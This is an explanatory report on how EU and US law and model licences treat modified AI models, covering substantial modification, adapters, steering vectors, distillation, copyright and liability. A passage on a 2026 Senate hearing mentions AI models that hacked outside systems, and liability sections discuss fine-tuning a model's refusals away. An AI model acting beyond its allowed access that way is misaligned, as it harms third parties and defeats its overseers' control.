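CERRE wants the AI Office to publish criteria for when a change affects compliance, with examples of changes that do and do not. It proposes sorting changes into four groups: changes to the model, such as fine-tuning and distillation; changes to the rest of the system, including system prompts that unlock new capabilities; changes to safeguards, such as filters; and organisational changes, such as to human oversight. Steering vectors are not on the list. A regulator could put a vector applied at run time in the system group and the same vector, saved as a bias, in the model group. The choice of group would not affect the outcome, because the test for every change is whether it affects compliance.

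CERRE thinks routine updates should generally stay outside the rules so that companies aren't discouraged from improving their products. It suggests periodic reviews of the updates' combined effect, so that many small updates don't add up to a large unexamined change. If each monthly update is allowed to lower a tool's accuracy for one group by one percentage point from the previous version, accuracy for that group could fall 12 points in a year. A regulator could also prevent this by requiring providers to compare each update with the version they originally assessed.

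Other recommendations concern gaps in the Act. A company that modifies a system has no clear duty to tell the original provider about the change, and a provider that sells through an API may have no way of finding out. It is also unclear whether a vendor that tries a new version on some users is still testing or has already put a modified system into service. Agents create a harder problem, because an agent with access to a company's files might start comparing job applicants as part of a broader task, even though nobody chose that purpose for it.

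CERRE's members, including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, gave support or input to its series of papers, and they have an interest in light rules for updates. CERRE states that its members bear no responsibility for the content. Its examples are useful whether or not one accepts its preference for leaving routine updates alone.

The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 don't settle these questions. *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) explains that the guidelines deal only with classification and that guidance on compliance is to follow. The consultation ran until 23 June, but IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reported that the final version had no clear date. In June, CERRE wrote that the AI Office was also preparing guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the supply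 chain.

### The postponed timetable

The 2026 Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the Act, postponed the main high-risk rules from August 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems with a listed use, such as hiring or credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices. Article 25 is among the postponed rules, so a company that repurposes a chatbot to screen job applicants today does not yet have duties under it.

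The delay arose partly because the technical standards were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, in October 2026. The others were still in development.

Systems already on the market before the relevant date have a grace period. The provider can keep selling units of the same type and model without meeting the new requirements as long as the design stays the same. A significant change to the design after that date ends the grace period. This test differs from the one for substantial modification, and the regulation's explanatory text doesn't define "significant" or specify whether a planned change counts. A vendor that releases a CV tool in November 2027 therefore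 has a reason to avoid large updates after December, even ones that would make the tool fairer.

### Predetermined change control plans for medical devices

The United States has a more developed system for planned changes, but only for medical devices. Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explicit authority over predetermined change control plans in 2022, and the agency published final guidance on these plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024. The maker of a device, such as software for detecting tumours in scans, submits a plan with its application to sell the device. If the FDA authorises both, the maker can later make the planned changes without applying again for each one.

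A plan has three parts. The maker describes the specific changes it intends to make, sets out how it will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks, including how several changes might interact. The device must keep its intended use. If the maker wants to go beyond the plan or can't meet its test criteria, the ordinary rules apply again and the maker may have to submit a new application.

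The main difference from the EU's approach to hiring and credit tools is that a regulator examines the plan before the maker relies on it. This review makes it harder to get an exemption with a vague list of possible updates, but it takes time and the regulator needs enough experts.

The same structure would work for changes to a language model. Suppose the bank plans to use either a steering vector or an adapter to adjust how cautiously its chatbot rates loan applications. The figures in the table are illustrative.

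| Part of the plan | Steering vector | LoRA adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted changes | Recalculate the vector at layer 16 from new pairs of answers; vary its strength between 80% and 120% of the original | Retrain on new examples of the same kind; keep the rank at 16 and the base model unchanged |
| Testing | Test several strengths across the range, in every language the bank offers | Train several times and test each resulting adapter on questions kept out of training |
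| Limits for release | Error rates for each group of applicants rise by no more than one percentage point from the version first assessed | The same |
| Main risks to assess | Incoherent text, side effects on other subjects, worse answers in some languages | Side effects from the content of the data, variation between training runs |
| If something goes wrong | Switch off the vector or restore the previous one | Detach the adapter or restore the previous one |

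The bank has to test steering strengths between the weakest and the strongest because, as Cao and colleagues found, harm doesn't rise steadily with strength. It also has to train several adapters because results vary between runs. A plan that limited only the adapter's size would be of little use because it would allow any training data.

If the bank saved the vector as a bias, the plan would need the same behavioural limits and a procedure for replacing the model file and keeping the old one.

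### Definitions in Colorado and California

Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, also gave some of those who modify AI systems the responsibilities of developers. It defined an "intentional and substantial modification" as a deliberate change to an AI system that creates a new, reasonably foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful unequal treatment because of characteristics such as age or race. The legislature postponed the law from February to June 2026 and has since revisited it, so companies need to check which version is in force.

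The Colorado definition covers fewer kinds of harm than the EU's, because a change that only makes a system less secure does not count. It is stricter about planned changes, exempting only those that result from a system's continued learning. Even then, the deployer or its contractor must have determined the changes in the first impact assessment, and they must appear in the technical documentation. An engineer's planned retraining would still count if it created a new risk of discrimination. The bank could also meet the definition with a prompt, for instance by telling a loan-rating chatbot to be cautious about applicants with career breaks, which could disadvantage women.

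California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems for the public to publish information about their training data, such as its sources and whether it includes personal information or copyrighted works. The law also counts anyone who substantially modifies such a system as a developer. It defines a substantial modification as a new version, release or other update that materially changes functionality or performance, "including the results of retraining or fine tuning".

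The last phrase more naturally covers fine-tuning only if it makes a material difference, since the phrase gives examples of updates that do, though it could also be read as covering all fine-tuning. On the first reading, the bank would have to publish information about the 5,000 answers used to train its adapter only if the adapter materially changed the chatbot.

A system prompt could also materially change performance, but it has no training data to describe. The 200 pairs of answers used to compute the steering vector are harder to classify. Calculating an average isn't training in the usual sense, but AB 2013 includes testing in its definition of training, so the law might cover the pairs if the bank also used them to test the vector. Because the duty is to describe training data, the law fits the adapter better than the other three versions.

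### The bank's position under the high-risk rules

The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing whether people are creditworthy, but not explaining investments. The bank's chatbot is therefore not high-risk in any of its four versions. If the bank has it rate loan applicants instead, the bank becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even with the unaltered model. The bank is already the provider of its own chatbot system, so this result doesn't depend on Article 25, which matters if the bank buys a finished system from a vendor.

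| What the bank does | Result once the high-risk rules apply | Does the technique matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Explains investments with any of the four versions | Not a high-risk system | No |
| Rates loan applicants with its own chatbot | Provider of a high-risk system | No |
| Buys a vendor's loan-rating tool and sells it under its own name | Provider, subject to any contract with the vendor | No |
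| Adds one of the four versions to that tool, within the vendor's assessed plan | No substantial modification | Only if the plan is limited to certain techniques |
| Adds one of the four versions outside the plan, and accuracy falls below the required level | Substantial modification, so the bank becomes the provider | Only for what the bank has to test |

These rules treat the run-time steering vector and the saved bias alike, which a test based on changed parameters cannot do. They also cover system prompts without making every user a modifier, because most prompts change neither a system's purpose nor its compliance.

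The bank may have more trouble getting information. Under Article 25, the provider of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with whoever supplies its components, covering the information and access the provider needs. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt unless they are supplying a general-purpose model. If the bank uses a downloaded model to rate loan applicants, it would need an agreement with the model's developer, who may not know the bank is using it.

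A rule based on purpose also does not cover some serious changes. If the bank trained its adapter on reckless investment advice, the chatbot would keep its unlisted purpose and so would not become high-risk. The bank would not need a conformity assessment under the AI Act, although it would need one for a careful, unmodified chatbot that rated loan applicants. Financial regulation would still apply to the advice, and the EU's product liability rules use the term "substantial modification" separately.

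## How licences and bills define a derivative model

Neither the EU's compute threshold nor its list of high-risk uses covers a bank that trains its chatbot to give reckless investment advice. A legislator could cover such cases by attaching duties to the original model and extending them to everything made from it, however small the change. Many licences for open-weight models work this way. The fullest attempt in legislation is California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024 but the governor vetoed.

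### Covered model derivatives in SB 1047

The bill was meant to prevent critical harms, such as mass casualties or cyberattacks causing at least $500 million of damage. It applied to "covered models", which were mainly those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost of over $100 million. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), also listed four kinds of "covered model derivative":

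- an unmodified copy of a covered model
- a copy with post-training modifications unrelated to fine-tuning
- a copy fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of over $10 million
- a copy combined with other software

A post-training modification was any change to a model's capabilities "by any means", such as giving it access to tools or removing its safeguards. Fine-tuning meant adjusting the model's weights "by exposing it to additional data".

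Most of the duties fell on the developer of the covered model, even if someone else made the derivative. Before training, the developer needed a safety protocol that included a way to test whether derivatives would pose an unreasonable risk. It also had to take reasonable care to make critical harms traceable to the derivative that caused them. The developer had to report safety incidents within 72 hours and be able to shut a model down, but these two duties extended only to derivatives it controlled.

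Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of over $10 million, created a new covered model and became its developer. For the smallest covered models, the compute threshold was 30% of the original training compute, close to the European Commission's one third. But the threshold did not rise with the size of the original model, so for a model trained with 10²⁷ operations it was only 3%.

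The $10 million condition in the third category is a problem because, read literally, it excludes smaller amounts of fine-tuning. If 10²⁶ operations cost $100 million, $10 million pays for 10²⁵, so the category would cover only fine-tuning that uses between 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁵ operations. If the price of computing fell by two-thirds, 3 × 10²⁵ operations would cost $10 million and the category would be empty.

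The legislature probably did not intend this. According to a summary by the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024), the July 2024 version had only the compute threshold. Another law firm, Pillsbury, described the later text as covering fine-tuned models in general, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* also treated a fine-tuned model as a derivative until it passed the compute threshold. The bill was vetoed, so no court had to choose between the wording and the apparent intention.

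### The bank's four versions under SB 1047

The bank's 70-billion-parameter model took 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so it would not have been a covered model. The table describes a hypothetical case in which the bank had downloaded a covered model instead.

| Version | Most natural category | Source of doubt |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Unmodified copy | A prompt that changes capabilities could count as a modification "by any means" |
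| Steering vector at run time | Modification unrelated to fine-tuning | Greater caution may not be a change in capabilities |
| Same vector saved as a bias | Modification unrelated to fine-tuning | The bank ran 200 pairs of answers through the model to obtain the vector |
| LoRA adapter | Fine-tuned copy | The original weights stay the same, and training costs far less than $10 million |

The saved bias is probably not fine-tuning, because the bill defined a model weight as a parameter adjusted through training, and the bank obtained the bias by subtracting averages. The adapter's parameters do come from training, but at the price used above that training costs less than a dollar, so on a literal reading the adapter doesn't belong in the third category. On that reading, the run-time steering vector could produce a derivative even though the adapter did not.

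In practice, this would hardly matter to the bank. All four versions run inside a chatbot, which combines the model with other software, so they all fit the fourth category. Even an unmodified copy would have been a derivative. The bill therefore avoided the problem of treating a steering vector differently from an identical bias. But the label "derivative" doesn't help a regulator find the dangerous versions, because it applies equally whether the bank adds an adapter that makes the chatbot's answers cautious, one that makes them reckless, or none.

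The literal reading would matter more to someone who published only the weights of a cheaply fine-tuned model, with no software. An adapter published by itself was outside the definition on any reading, because every category required a copy of the covered model and the bank's 17-megabyte adapter file doesn't contain one. A derivative would exist only once somebody attached the adapter to the model.

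### Derivative clauses in model licences

A licence sets the conditions on which a developer lets others use its model. Unlike SB 1047, the main licences put the duties on whoever distributes the model or a derivative.

The OpenRAIL-M licence from BigScience (2022), an open research collaboration, has one of the broadest definitions. It covers all modifications to a model and all works based on it. It also covers any other model that someone creates by transferring patterns from the original's weights, parameters, activations or output to make the new model perform similarly. Anyone who distributes a derivative must include the original use restrictions in their own legal terms, supply a copy of the licence and mark the files they changed. Offering the model as an online service counts as distribution.

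Those restrictions can matter more than the paperwork. The licence forbids fully automated decisions that create a binding obligation, so a bank using a model under it could not let its chatbot approve loans by itself. The ban would cover the unaltered model and all four of the bank's versions.

BigCode, a project that adapted the licence for a model that writes code, gives quantisation, fine-tuning, adapters and prompt-tuning as examples of modifications. Prompt-tuning trains a soft prompt and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. A run-time steering vector also leaves them unchanged, so there is a good argument that it counts as a modification too. An ordinary system prompt looks more like use. BigCode's explanation is not entirely clear about finished products, because it lists chatbots as an example of use but treats a coding assistant built on a fine-tuned model as a modification.

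Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, last changed in April 2026, apply to its open-weight Gemma models before Gemma 4. Their definition closely follows BigScience's but replaces "activations" with "operations". If Google ends the agreement because of a breach, the user must delete all copies of Gemma and its derivatives.

Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) uses the term "derivative works" without defining it. A company that distributes a product containing Llama or a derivative must supply the licence and prominently display "Built with Llama". If it uses Llama or Llama's outputs to create, train, fine-tune or otherwise improve an AI model that it makes available, it must also start the model's name with "Llama".

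Google's naming rule is almost the opposite of Meta's, which makes a model's descent visible in its name. In its *Gemma model variant naming & attribution guidelines*, Google asks people not to put "gemma" in a new model's name, though they may add it afterwards in the address where they publish the model. Google wants to prevent people from thinking that its own team made the model.

Stability AI (2024) names "low-rank adaptation" (LoRA) models as derivative works of image models such as Stable Diffusion. The table compares these licences with SB 1047.

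| Text | Model trained on outputs | Adapter distributed without its base model | Naming or display |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Not a derivative | Not a derivative | No rule |
| BigScience's OpenRAIL-M | Derivative if meant to perform similarly | Probably a derivative | No rule on names |
| Gemma terms | Derivative if meant to perform similarly | Probably a derivative | Separate guidelines against "gemma" in the name |
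| Llama 4 licence | Naming duty | Unclear, but the naming duty may apply | Name begins with "Llama"; products containing it display "Built with Llama" |
| Stability AI's licence | Derivative | Derivative | Display "Powered by Stability AI" |

The entries for OpenRAIL-M and Gemma are marked "probably" because neither licence mentions adapters. An adapter is a file of trained changes to a model, so it is easy to describe as a modification of the model or a work based on it. BigCode's examples support this reading for its own version of OpenRAIL. A Llama adapter contains none of Meta's parameters, so the licence's "Built with Llama" requirement may not apply to the file alone. But its maker used Llama to train it, so if an adapter counts as an AI model, its name must begin with "Llama".

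These clauses do not apply to some of the latest open models. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) announced that the model would use Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that lets people release modified versions on different terms and use them for any purpose. Meta chose the same licence for Muse Glimmer, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). A company that builds on either model has few duties to pass on, though the older licences still apply to the older models.

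### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. The developer sends the teacher many prompts, saves the answers and trains the student on them. With access to the teacher's probabilities for each token, the developer can train the student to match those instead. The training program then reduces

loss = −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability the teacher assigns to token i, and qᵢ is the student's. Suppose the teacher assigns probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to three possible tokens, and the student assigns them 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. With natural logarithms, the loss is 1.00. It falls to its minimum of 0.80 when the student's probabilities match the teacher's.

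The student can differ from the teacher in size and architecture, and its parameters can start as random numbers. It may therefore behave much like the teacher without sharing any of the teacher's parameters. Developers often distil their own models to produce versions that are cheaper to run. Meta, for example, distilled the 30-billion-parameter Muse Glimmer from its model Muse.

A student model of this kind was not a derivative under SB 1047, because it was not a copy. The bill dealt with the danger indirectly, by requiring each developer to address in its safety protocol the possibility that someone would use its model to create another dangerous covered model.

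New York's RAISE Act, as first signed, went further and covered some distilled models. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) says the law defined distillation as using a larger model or its output to train a smaller one with similar or equivalent capabilities. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that a March 2026 amendment removed the distillation provision. The amended text, published by the New York State Senate, counts compute the same way as California's SB 53. A distilled model trained with less than 10²⁶ operations is now outside the definition, regardless of which model it was distilled from.

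The licences cover distillation more directly, but with different limits. Under the OpenRAIL-M and Gemma definitions, a distilled model counts as a derivative only if the developer intends it to perform similarly to the original. Suppose the bank has a Gemma model write 5,000 cautious answers and trains an unrelated model on them. The bank wants the second model to resemble Gemma on one subject, and it is unclear whether this is enough. If the bank used Gemma's text to train a spam filter, it would not be trying to make the filter perform like Gemma. Google also specifies that outputs are not derivatives, so the licence's duties don't apply to the 5,000 answers, though they may apply to a model trained on them.

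According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, the Llama 2 and Llama 3 licences did not allow people to train other models on Llama's outputs, but the licences from Llama 3.1 onwards do. Meta distinguishes models trained this way from derivative works. They don't need the "Built with Llama" label because they may not contain any part of Llama, but their names must begin with "Llama". The Llama 4 licence sets no minimum amount of Llama-generated data, so the naming rule could apply to a model trained on one such dataset among hundreds.

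Stability AI forbids using its models' outputs to create or improve a foundational generative model, but exempts its own models and derivative works. Since it defines derivative works to include models derived from outputs, the exemption, read literally, would allow most of what the ban forbids.

Hacker and Holweg place distillation at the top of their scale of customisation. They argue that regulators should presume that a model distilled from one above a compute threshold has similar generality and capabilities, unless there is evidence to the contrary. This would correct a weakness of the Commission's method, which leaves out the teacher model's training. The developer of a student model trained only to summarise letters could still rebut the presumption by showing that the model does little else.

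### Contract terms and copyright

A licence can call something a derivative even if copyright law does not. In US copyright law, a derivative work must be substantially similar to a particular earlier work, as Henderson and Lemley (2024) explain in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*. A film based on a novel can meet this condition, but a distilled student model seems unlikely to if none of its parameters match its teacher's. Stability AI's licence separately lists derivative works under US copyright law and a broader group of models that the licence itself defines. BigCode describes its licence as a contract that includes a copyright licence.

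The difference matters because a copyright owner can sue anyone who copies the work without permission, whereas a contract generally binds only the people who agreed to it. The bank would be bound if it clicked "I Accept" before downloading Llama from Meta. But people regularly re-upload models with the licence changed or missing, and someone who downloads such a copy may never have agreed to the original licence.

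Henderson and Lemley think US copyright probably does not protect model weights. Their first reason is that copyright requires a human author. Developers choose the data and the training method, but an automated process determines the individual numbers. The US Copyright Office has compared prompts to instructions given to a commissioned artist, and Henderson and Lemley think the comparison also fits training. Their second reason is that weights are functional, and copyright does not protect procedures or methods of operation.

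Copyright protects compiled software, which, like a model's weights, is a long series of numbers that people can't read. Henderson and Lemley argue that the weights are different because compiled software is a translation of code that a programmer wrote, while nobody wrote the weights in this sense. They also doubt that a developer could claim the weights as a compilation of its training data, because developers mostly collect that data automatically and don't own it. The code that runs the model is more likely to be protected, but users can replace it with other software.

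On this reasoning, the bank would have no copyright in its adapter or steering vector either. The system prompt is the only one of the four changes that a person wrote word by word, so it might be protected by copyright if it were creative enough, though three short instructions probably aren't.

Without copyright, developers have to rely mainly on contract law, but some American courts refuse to enforce a contract that forbids copying what copyright doesn't protect. Because terms that stop competitors from training on a model's outputs restrict competition, Henderson and Lemley expect them to be harder to enforce than terms against harmful uses.

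As of December 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court to enforce its rules on responsible use, despite clear evidence of misuse. Meta had sent copyright takedown notices to websites hosting unofficial copies of its first Llama model, but gave up as the copies spread and people contested the notices.

The answer may differ in the EU, which has a separate right for those who invest in creating a database. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) argues that this right could protect weights as a collection of individually retrievable numbers, even if the weights have no author. The paper extends the argument to fine-tuned models. If courts accepted it, a European developer could have a claim against people who never agreed to its licence.

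A separate dispute is whether weights contain copies of the works used in training. The US Copyright Office considers anything contained in a model's weights a fixed copy, but *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) objects that no court decision supports this. If a model contains such a copy, downloading the model to a company's server creates another, which may infringe copyright unless the US fair use exception applies. The bank would face this risk as soon as it downloaded the model, before making any changes.

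A legislature can impose duties on a model's licensees without settling who owns the weights. California's AI Transparency Act, which Henderson and Lemley describe, requires developers to put hidden disclosures in AI-generated content. A developer that licenses its system must contractually require the licensee to keep this function. If the developer learns that a licensee has modified the system so that it can no longer include the disclosures, the developer must revoke the licence within 96 hours. The Act itself then requires the licensee to stop using the system, so this duty doesn't depend on copyright in the weights.

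## Who is responsible for harm from a modified open-weight model

A licence binds the companies that agree to it, but a person harmed by a modified model may never have seen it. That person has to rely on liability law, which determines who must pay compensation. Courts dealt with a similar problem long before AI, when factories altered machines that then injured workers. The workers often sued the manufacturer, which argued that the machine was no longer the one it had sold.

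### Altered products in American law

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, stated the best-known rule in section 402A of its Restatement (Second) of Torts, published in 1965. A Restatement is not a statute, but courts in many states adopted this section. It makes a business that sells a defective and unreasonably dangerous product strictly liable, which means the business must pay for the physical harm the product causes even if it took all possible care. The rule applies only if the product reaches the user "without substantial change in the condition in which it is sold".

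Read literally, this condition protects a manufacturer whenever a customer has significantly altered its product, but many courts make an exception for alterations the manufacturer could have foreseen. Hacker and Holweg quote a 1995 Ohio decision, *Welch Sand & Gravel v. O & K Trojan*, which held that manufacturers are not responsible for every misuse, but that failing to design a product "to prevent a foreseeable misuse" can be a defect.

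New York's highest court took a narrower view in *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980). An employer had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine, and the machine injured a worker's hand. The court ruled that a manufacturer is not responsible when someone else destroys a key safety feature, "however foreseeable that modification may have been".

The two decisions suggest different answers for AI. Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse to help with weapons, and somebody else fine-tunes the refusals away. On the New York view, the second person removed the guard and is responsible for the result. On the Ohio view, a court would consider whether the developer could have foreseen the removal and designed the model to prevent it. The developer of an open-weight model can foresee the removal. It is harder to establish whether the developer could have prevented it, because developers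 are still working on safeguards that survive fine-tuning.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) explicitly covers both software and people who alter products. It replaces a 1985 directive, and member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service from that day. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) set this start date, which was one day later in the original text.

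Under the European Union's product liability directive, a claimant has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect or causal link is likely, and the court must then presume it unless the defendant proves otherwise. The directive's recitals give machine learning as an example of such complexity, and claimants who rely on this rule don't have to explain how the AI system works.

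Software is a product under the directive, whether customers install it or use it over the internet, and the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. Information is not a product, so a company that publishes only a file of parameters might argue that the file is information, since it does nothing until other software runs it. That argument weakens once somebody builds the file into a chatbot, because the directive's definition of a component includes intangible items.

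Only individuals can claim compensation, and only for certain kinds of damage:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, unless the owner uses it only for professional purposes
- destruction or corruption of data that the owner does not use for professional purposes

Purely financial losses, discrimination and violations of privacy do not by themselves create liability under the directive. If the bank's chatbot persuades a customer to put €20,000 into a fund that collapses, the customer can't use the directive to recover the money, whichever of the four methods the bank used. The customer would have to rely on contract law, national tort law (the general law on compensation for harm) or financial regulation, which still apply.

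Hacker and Holweg give an example that the directive is more likely to cover. A company trains a chatbot with human ratings but leaves psychological warning signs out of the training, and the chatbot then gives suicidal advice in a sensitive conversation. If the user is injured or dies, the directive provides compensation for that kind of damage.

### When a modifier becomes the manufacturer

Under Article 8(2), a company counts as the manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service. Article 4(18) defines a substantial modification. If product safety law already has a threshold for the product, that threshold applies. Otherwise the modification must meet two conditions:

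1. It changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee.
2. It changes the nature of the hazard, creates a new hazard or increases the risk.

The recitals are less strict because they accept either a changed function or a changed risk profile, but the article takes precedence. Neither mentions parameters or computing power, so a steering vector applied at run time and the same vector saved as a bias should be treated the same way. An adapter that only made the bank's chatbot more cautious would probably not meet the second condition, while one trained on reckless advice could meet both.

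It is harder to decide whether a modification to an open-weight model is outside the original developer's control. Under the directive, a manufacturer has control if it "authorises or consents to" the modification, and an open licence expressly allows modification. Read literally, the directive could leave the developer responsible for a defect that the bank introduced.

The developer can counter that, under the recitals, a manufacturer does not consent to the addition of a component merely by making it technically possible or by not prohibiting it. But an open licence goes further, because it gives permission. A court could still reasonably decide that permission for everyone to make any change is not consent to a particular change the developer never saw.

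A manufacturer also keeps control if it can supply updates. The developer of an open model can publish a new version but can't install it on the bank's computers. Until courts rule on these points, developers can't be sure that someone else's modification ends their responsibility.

Article 11 lets companies escape liability if they can prove certain facts:

| Who | What they have to prove |
|---|---|
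| Original manufacturer | The defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market. This doesn't help if the defect comes from software or a substantial modification within the manufacturer's control. |
| Maker of a component | The defect comes from the design of the finished product, or from instructions given by that product's manufacturer. |
| Modifier | The defect relates to a part that the modification did not affect. |
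| Any of them | Nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. |

The modifier's defence works well for products with separate parts. A garage that changes a car's brakes can show that the airbag failed for a different reason. A language model is much harder to divide into separate parts. If the bank adds a steering vector at layer 16, every later layer receives different activations, and narrow fine-tuning can change a model's answers on unrelated subjects. So the bank could not escape liability just by showing that it left nearly all the weights unchanged.

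If several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them. The company that pays can then try to recover a share from the others. A contract can change how the companies divide the cost, but it can't reduce what the injured person receives.

### Free and open-source models

The directive does not apply to free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. If a company builds such software into its own product, the company, rather than the original authors, is liable for the software's defects. A bank that used a model released by volunteers could therefore be liable for defects already in the model when the bank downloaded it.

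It is less clear whether the exemption covers an open-weight model from a large company. The directive includes products that companies supply free of charge in the course of business, which could include a model released to attract customers to paid services. The licence also matters, since the recitals describe free and open-source software as software that anyone can freely use, modify and redistribute. Apache 2.0 fits this description better than older model licences that prohibit certain uses.

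The exemption can leave an injured person without a claim under the directive. Suppose a hobbyist removes a model's safeguards and publishes the result for free, and someone is hurt following its advice on mixing household chemicals. The directive doesn't cover the hobbyist, and the original developer, if it acted commercially, can argue that its own version would have refused to answer. The injured person would then probably have to sue under national tort law and prove that somebody was careless.

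### One test for providers and manufacturers

Hacker and Holweg propose that anyone who becomes a new provider under the AI Act by substantially modifying a model should also count as a new manufacturer under the Product Liability Directive, if the other conditions of the directive's Article 8(2) are met. The directive refers to product safety law for the meaning of "substantial modification", and they argue that the AI Act should supply the definition because it is the most specific safety law for AI. A company would then need to assess its change only once. If it changed parameters to remove a model's safeguards, for example, it would become both a provider and a manufacturer.

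This works only if courts also accept Hacker and Holweg's broad test for who becomes a provider. If they used the European Commission's one-third rule alone, a company could remove a model's safeguards with very little computing power without becoming a provider or a manufacturer. A court could avoid that result by finding that the AI Act has no suitable threshold for an ordinary chatbot, since its definition of substantial modification was written for systems that undergo a conformity assessment. The court would then apply the directive's own two conditions.

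There is also a case for keeping the tests separate, because a provider has to prepare documents in advance even if its model never harms anyone, while a manufacturer pays only after a defective product has caused damage. The law could reasonably hold a small company liable for a dangerous adapter without requiring every small company to document its adapters for a regulator.

### Running the original model for comparison

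Hacker and Holweg suggest deciding who caused the harm by testing whether the unmodified model produces the same harmful output. If it doesn't do so in a statistically significant number of cases, only the modifier is liable. If it does, the original provider is liable. If both the original model and the modification contributed, both companies may be liable for the full amount.

Suppose a modified model gives a dangerous answer in 150 of 1,000 trials. If the original gives it in only one, the modification is the likely cause. If the original gives it in 100, both contributed, and a court could estimate the modification's share as

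(15% − 10%) / 15% = 1/3

Hacker and Holweg don't propose this formula, but the companies could use something like it to divide the cost between themselves.

A tester who runs too few trials can miss a dangerous answer. A model that gives one 5% of the time has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of not giving it in 20 trials. The tester also has to use the same system prompt, settings and conversation as in the original incident, since some models misbehave only in particular contexts. Open weights make the comparison easier, because anyone who kept the downloaded file can repeat it.

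A more serious limitation is that the test shows which change produced the behaviour, but not who should have prevented it. If someone fine-tunes away a model's refusals, the original will pass and the modifier will bear all the responsibility, even if the developer knew before release that an hour of cheap training could remove the refusals. The main disagreement about open-weight models is whether the developer should share responsibility in such a case.

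### The case for holding the first developer responsible

Supporters of holding the first developer responsible argue that it has the money, expertise and knowledge of the model to prevent harm. It also decides whether to release the weights, and nobody can reverse a release. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, it acknowledged that it could not recall copies that people had already downloaded or add safeguards to them. If the developer doesn't have to pay for later harm, it has less reason to test carefully before release.

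Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, has compared AI to a defective toy car. Parents can sue the maker if the toy injures their child, and he sees no reason to treat AI differently, according to his office's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025). He repeated the argument at a September 2026 hearing, after AI companies disclosed that their models had hacked outside systems. If a recklessly made product shuts down a bank or a hospital, he said, "it's the people who made it who should be responsible". At the same hearing, Paul Ohm, a Georgetown University law professor, urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

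The toy car is a good comparison for a model that fails as sold. It is less useful for a modified model, because a toymaker would not normally be responsible for harm caused by a car that a neighbour had rebuilt with a larger motor.

### The case for holding the modifier responsible

The opposing view is that a developer can't foresee or control what other people do with its model. This was a common objection to California's SB 1047, which extended a developer's duty of care to derivatives of its models. In 2024 the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued that the bill would punish developers for other people's misuse, which no developer can fully predict. She and other critics expected companies to release fewer open models in response, which would hurt universities and small firms. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, replied that it required reasonable care only from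 developers of the most powerful models.

Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, agree that the original developer is unlikely to predict or prevent every risk from later changes. They add that a company that adapts a model for one field may foresee the risks there more easily. The bank, for example, knows its customers will ask about pensions, while the developer may not know the bank exists. But the modifier may not know how the original model was trained or which safeguards its own changes could damage.

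The two sides are partly talking about predicting different things. No developer could have predicted the bank's particular adapter, but any developer of an open model can predict that somebody will try to remove its safeguards, and can test before release how dangerous the model would then be, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. This supports making the first developer responsible for common modifications that it could have tested, and the modifier responsible for risks that depend on its own data or customers. A court would still have to decide how much testing was reasonable.

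### The AI LEAD Act

A US Senate bill shows how hard it is to write this division into law. Hawley and Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, introduced the *AI LEAD Act* in September 2025. It would let people sue AI developers for careless design, inadequate warnings or broken promises about the product. Developers would also be strictly liable for a product that was unreasonably dangerous when they sold or distributed it.

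A deployer, meaning anyone who uses or operates the system, would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. The bill defines a substantial modification as a deliberate change by a deployer that

- the developer had not "authorized or reasonably anticipated" when the product left its control, and
- changes the product's purpose, function, design or manner of use.

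Changes that only reduce risk do not count as substantial modifications. The original developer would not be strictly liable for harm caused solely by a substantial modification, but people could still sue the developer for careless design or inadequate warnings.

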